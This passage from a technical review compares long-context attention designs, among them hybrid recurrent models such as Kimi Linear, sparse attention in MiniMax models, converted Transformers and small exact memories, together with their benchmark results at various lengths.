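| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Finding code in a repository (RepoQA) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
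| Writing code with a given library | 32.8 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 37.1 |
| Describing a code change | 33.2 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| Average | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear has the best average and wins five of the eight tests. The paper's own table contradicts the abstract's claim that it beats full attention on every task. Full attention is ahead by less than two points on LongBench v2, Frames and describing code changes. The LongBench v2 difference is well within the margin of error for 503 questions. The Frames difference matters more than its size suggests, because its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and MiniMax's hybrid fell behind on multi-hop questions.

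The other two hybrids have lower averages than full attention, although each differs from Kimi Linear in only one respect. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did slightly better than full attention on short tasks but worse on long ones. A developer who had tested only that hybrid on short tasks would have concluded that it could replace full attention.

The evidence for using three recurrent layers per full-attention layer is weaker than the evidence from the comparison itself. The researchers chose this ratio by comparing the perplexity of small models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Validation perplexity was 5.65 at three to one, 5.66 at one to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.77 with full attention alone. Such small differences on short sequences are almost no evidence about recall at 128,000 tokens, so another ratio might work better on long inputs.

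### What could explain the disagreement

The two companies tested different hybrids, so both results can be right. Several differences could account for them.

The efficient layers differ in how they handle old information. Lightning Attention can't correct an old entry, and a sliding window discards everything outside the window. Kimi Delta Attention corrects old entries and learns how fast each column of its memory should fade. In small tests of copying, recall and tracking, Zhang and colleagues found it did best at every length, while Mamba-2, which fades old entries but doesn't correct them, failed all three.

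Position encoding may matter just as much. Kimi Linear lost its whole advantage over the full-attention model when its full-attention layers used rotary encoding. M2 uses rotary encoding throughout, and MiniMax mentions adjusting but not removing it in the sliding-window experiments. Liu and colleagues' small hybrids, described in an earlier section, also did better on long inputs without position encoding in their full-attention layers.

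MiniMax-01 uses full attention in one layer out of eight, and Kimi Linear uses it in one out of four. This can't fully explain the difference between MiniMax's and Kimi Linear's results, because MiniMax varied the share of full attention in its M2 tests and every version still got worse. Those tests also changed a model's layers partway through training, whereas Kimi Linear was a hybrid from the start.

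Averages can also hide a deficit on a single task. If a hybrid lost 18 points on one of RULER's 13 tasks and nothing on the rest, its average would fall by only 1.4 points. Kimi Linear's average is three points above full attention's, but it could still have done much worse on one task and better on several others.

Scale is the hardest difference to rule out. MiniMax saw the multi-hop deficits only in larger models. Its M2 has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi Linear and was trained on about twenty times as much text as the models in the Kimi comparison. Moonshot has since built much larger hybrids, including Kimi K3, which Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 is nearly 60 times as large, with almost the same ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers. So the design can produce a leading open model, but finding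 out whether it makes K3 perform worse on long inputs would require a full-attention version of K3 trained on the same data.

The recurrent layer and the position encoding are the best-supported of these explanations, because changing either one was enough to bring Kimi Linear's average below that of full attention. This work shows that one carefully designed hybrid matched full attention on most tests at one model size, which is too little to conclude that hybrids do so in general.

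### Sparse attention in place of full attention

MiniMax kept full attention for only one generation. Its M3, from June 2026, uses sparse attention because an agent's context grows with every search result, file and error message, and full attention had come to need too much compute. Unlike a sliding window, sparse attention can still attend to a token it skipped earlier.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how the model selects what to read:

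1. A small extra attention head, the indexer, scores how well each earlier token matches the current query.
2. The text is in blocks of 128 tokens, and each block gets the score of its best token.
3. The model picks 16 blocks, always including the current one.
4. Ordinary attention reads those blocks, at most 2,048 tokens, and ignores the rest.

Scoring a block by its best token means that one relevant number can bring in the whole block, even if the other 127 tokens are irrelevant. But the indexer can't learn to recognize that token from prediction error alone, because a block is either selected or not. So the researchers train it to imitate the main attention's weights. After a short warm-up, they compare the two only within the blocks that the indexer has selected, so it gets no direct signal when it misses a block that would have helped.

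In a model with 109 billion parameters, sparse attention processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast, with about the same scores on standard benchmarks. On RULER at 8,000 tokens, the model scored 84.2 when trained with sparse attention from scratch and 77.2 when converted from full attention, compared with 79.8 for full attention. The model attends to only 16 blocks of text, which is a quarter of the roughly 64 blocks in an 8,000-token text but about 0.2% of the roughly 7,800 in a million-token text. Good scores at 8,000 tokens are therefore weak evidence that the model can select the right blocks at a million tokens, where the choice is much harder.

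MiniMax reports that M3 uses a twentieth of the previous generation's compute per token at a million tokens, and that sparse attention matched full attention on most capabilities in its tests. The company had rejected every hybrid for M2, but its newer M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses sparse attention in all 68 of its attention layers. MiniMax reports that M4's cache is a quarter of the previous version's size per token and that it generates text with eight times the throughput. Most of the cache sits on ordinary solid-state drives, and the model predicts which blocks it will need.

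Other developers have combined sparse and recurrent layers. 李 reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 of sparse attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each sparse attention layer. No layer in these models attends to the whole text, so answering a question about page 3 depends on an indexer selecting that page.

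Some evidence suggests that the remaining full-attention layers in a hybrid attend to far more tokens than necessary. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) restricted these layers in six released hybrids, including three Qwen3.5 models, without further training. During text generation, each restricted layer attended only to the first 256 tokens, a window of recent tokens, and a limited number of 32-token pages that best matched the query. A search program chose the limits for each layer. For every model, at least one setting preserved accuracy on all 21 long-context datasets, with averages within half a point of the original.

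The benefits varied. Qwen3.5-122B generated text 1.2 times as fast at 64,000 tokens and 2.2 times as fast at 256,000. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the search left most of the full-attention layers unchanged. The accuracy tests stopped at 64,000 tokens, so they don't cover the lengths where the speedups were larger. The method also saves no memory, because the model may use any page later.

Sparse attention doesn't make the computation per token constant either. The attention itself reads a fixed number of tokens, but the indexer that chooses them normally has to score every earlier token first. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) found that the indexer took 98% of the time a sparse layer of GLM-5.3-Flash spent processing a 10-million-token prompt.

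Their alternative groups similar keys into clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree. The model compares each query with a few large clusters, then with the smaller ones inside the best matches, and so on, so the work per query grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. At 10 million tokens, this made a layer of GLM-5.3-Flash 22.7 times as fast at reading the prompt and 4.6 times as fast at generating. Kubicek and colleagues report accuracy similar to the original model's on RULER and on PaperTrail, their own test of connecting facts across scientific papers. The faster search therefore did little harm, but both versions could still be poor at 10 million tokens, which is far beyond the length the model's developer advertises.

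### Speed at one length, accuracy at another

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) shows how a vendor presents such results. The company took an open full-attention model, replaced its attention with sparse attention, and trained it on sequences of up to two million tokens. It reports a perfect score on a needle test at one and two million tokens, 98% on the same test at six and twelve million, and 99.12% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. It also reports a speed 56 times that of a standard implementation of full attention, but this figure is for a single attention layer at a million tokens.

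The needle test therefore covers an input more than ninety times as long as the harder test. The model selected the right tokens from 12 million, which shows that its indexer can find a conspicuous sentence in an input that long. This is an achievement that a fixed-size window could not match. But Subquadratic recommends the model for reasoning over entire code repositories and for legal work in which a contract defines a term on page 2, qualifies it on page 12 and makes an exception on page 46. A needle test doesn't require the model to connect information in either of these ways. RULER's variable tracking comes somewhat closer to these tasks, but the company reports no such test for this model beyond 128,000 tokens.

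Its newer SubQ Savant, from December, has a RULER score at four million tokens and a LongBench v2 score, which is much better evidence. The practice of measuring speed and accuracy at different lengths is common, though, and academic papers do it too:

| Model or method | Speedup | Length for the speedup | Accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Up to 6 times, generating | 1 million | Eight tests at 128,000 |
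| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 7.6 times, generating | 1 million | Up to 128,000 |
| SubQ 1.1 Small | 56 times, one layer | 1 million | RULER at 128,000, needle test to 12 million |
| Sparse reading in Qwen3.5-122B | 2.2 times, generating | 256,000 | 21 datasets, up to 64,000 |
| Latent Sparse Attention in GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.6 times, one layer, generating | 10 million | RULER and PaperTrail, up to 10 million |

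In their survey of sparse methods, however, Kubicek and colleagues list accuracy and speed results at a million tokens for the designs used in models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai.

In an independent comparison by Yen and colleagues, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5-35B had far better recall at 128,000 tokens than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 30B. All three are hybrids, so the term is a poor guide to how well a model recalls.

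### Converting a trained Transformer

Developers can also make a hybrid by converting a trained Transformer. The converted models compared with sliding windows in an earlier section mostly had poor recall, but newer methods keep some of the original full-attention layers.

In Priming, Chattopadhyay and colleagues pick the attention layers that seem easiest to replace, train each new state space layer to imitate the layer it replaced, and then train the whole model. This takes less than 0.5% of the tokens used to train the original model. Their largest hybrid, based on Qwen3-32B, keeps half of the original's attention layers, uses about half as much memory, and reaches up to 2.3 times the generation throughput at 128,000 tokens.

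The hybrid also beat the original Qwen3-32B by an average of 3.8 points on reasoning tests, but this gain came from its additional training. When the original Transformer received the same training, the two models scored within about 1% of each other, so the conversion itself did little or no harm to reasoning. Reasoning tests are weak evidence about how well a model handles long inputs, though.

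Priming could also rank recurrent designs on long-context tasks, because its models differed only in their replacement layers. Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet beat those with Mamba-2, and hybrids with Gated KalmaNet beat both. Gated KalmaNet repeatedly computes the table that would best reproduce the key-value pairs it has read, giving older pairs less weight, rather than simply adding each fact to its table. A better recurrent memory therefore helps even when the model also has attention layers for looking things up.

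*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines why converted models often collapse on long tasks. Most conversions train the new model on fixed texts, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. When it later writes its own text, a small mistake changes the recurrent state, which makes the next mistake more likely. Some of the test models ended up repeating themselves or writing unrelated prose. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu had traced failures on long inputs to the same cause, states that never occur in training.

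In the remedy, called OPAL, the converted model generates its own continuations and the original Transformer scores every token. The continuations start at 512 tokens and grow to as many as 32,000. The researchers converted two 36-layer Transformers, keeping full attention in nine layers of each and using Gated DeltaNet in the other 27.

| | Share of original retrieval score kept | Average on mathematical reasoning |
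|---|---|---|
| Best of six earlier conversion methods | 68% | 21.6% |
| OPAL, two models | 100% | 67.6% and 72.2% |

The whole process took about 3 billion training tokens. The perfect retrieval result needs some qualification, because the needle tests went up to 32,000 tokens and the training had included artificial retrieval tasks of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The nine remaining attention layers, which Raje and colleagues also trained, could have done all the retrieval. Mathematics was a tougher test of the conversion than retrieval, and the converted models' scores were 83% and 93% of what the original models achieved.

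### Adding a small exact memory

A hybrid's cache still grows with the length of the text. Some researchers want to keep memory size fixed and use part of it to store a few tokens exactly, alongside or instead of a recurrent state. In Schmidhuber's test, for example, Gated DeltaNet averaged 1.7% on RULER retrieval at a million tokens, and 70.3% with an added memory called NoteBank.

Any such memory has to decide which tokens deserve a place. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) takes the answer from the delta rule, which already computes the error between a new value and what the state returns for its key:

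e_t = v_t − k_tᵀ S_{t−1}

The method, HOLA, keeps exact copies of the tokens with the largest corrections, measured by β_t ‖e_t‖. If the state has the notebook in the kitchen and the text puts it in the office, the error is large and HOLA keeps an exact copy of the token. It does not keep one when the text repeats that the umbrella is in the office, because the state already has that information and the error is close to zero.

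This is a sensible rule for text with a few surprises, and it needs no extra training signal. It helps less with a list of 5,000 part prices, because every line is a surprise and the memory can hold only some of them.

He and Garner (2025) instead train a small network to make the choice, using the tokens on either side of each candidate. Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *State Space Attention*, drop the recurrent state. Their model divides the text into chunks, keeps a fixed number of them, and applies ordinary attention to those. When a new chunk arrives, a small Transformer scores it against the stored chunks and discards the lowest-scoring one.

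In one experiment, the model reproduced a marked passage from a 3,072-token text 98.7% of the time, although it could hold only 128 tokens in memory. It succeeded 2.9% of the time when it discarded chunks at random and never when it discarded the oldest. But recurrent models scored 100%, because everything else in the text was noise they could ignore. The model did better than Gated DeltaNet and HOLA when it had to combine several lookups in a text short enough to fit in its memory.

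Training the scorer to choose which chunks to keep was hard, because ordinary training gives no signal that a discarded chunk would have helped with an answer a thousand tokens later. Çakar and Pehlevan therefore replay some of the failures with a discarded chunk put back, and reward the scorer for keeping that chunk if the answer becomes correct. In their tests with 400-million-parameter models, none learned retrieval without this step. After ordinary pretraining alone, the scorer chose chunks by their position rather than their content.

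Even with the full training, the model trailed full attention most on RULER. On long texts where a question needed several lookups, it came within a point of full attention if the source was at the beginning. No model in the comparison solved the task when the source could be anywhere in the text.

*Titan-Llama* (2026) adds a memory to a trained Llama model that reads text in segments. The memory compresses old text instead of storing it exactly. The combined model beat the full-attention baseline on RULER's common-word tasks at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and on finding one value among many keys at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It scored below full attention at every length when one question required several values.
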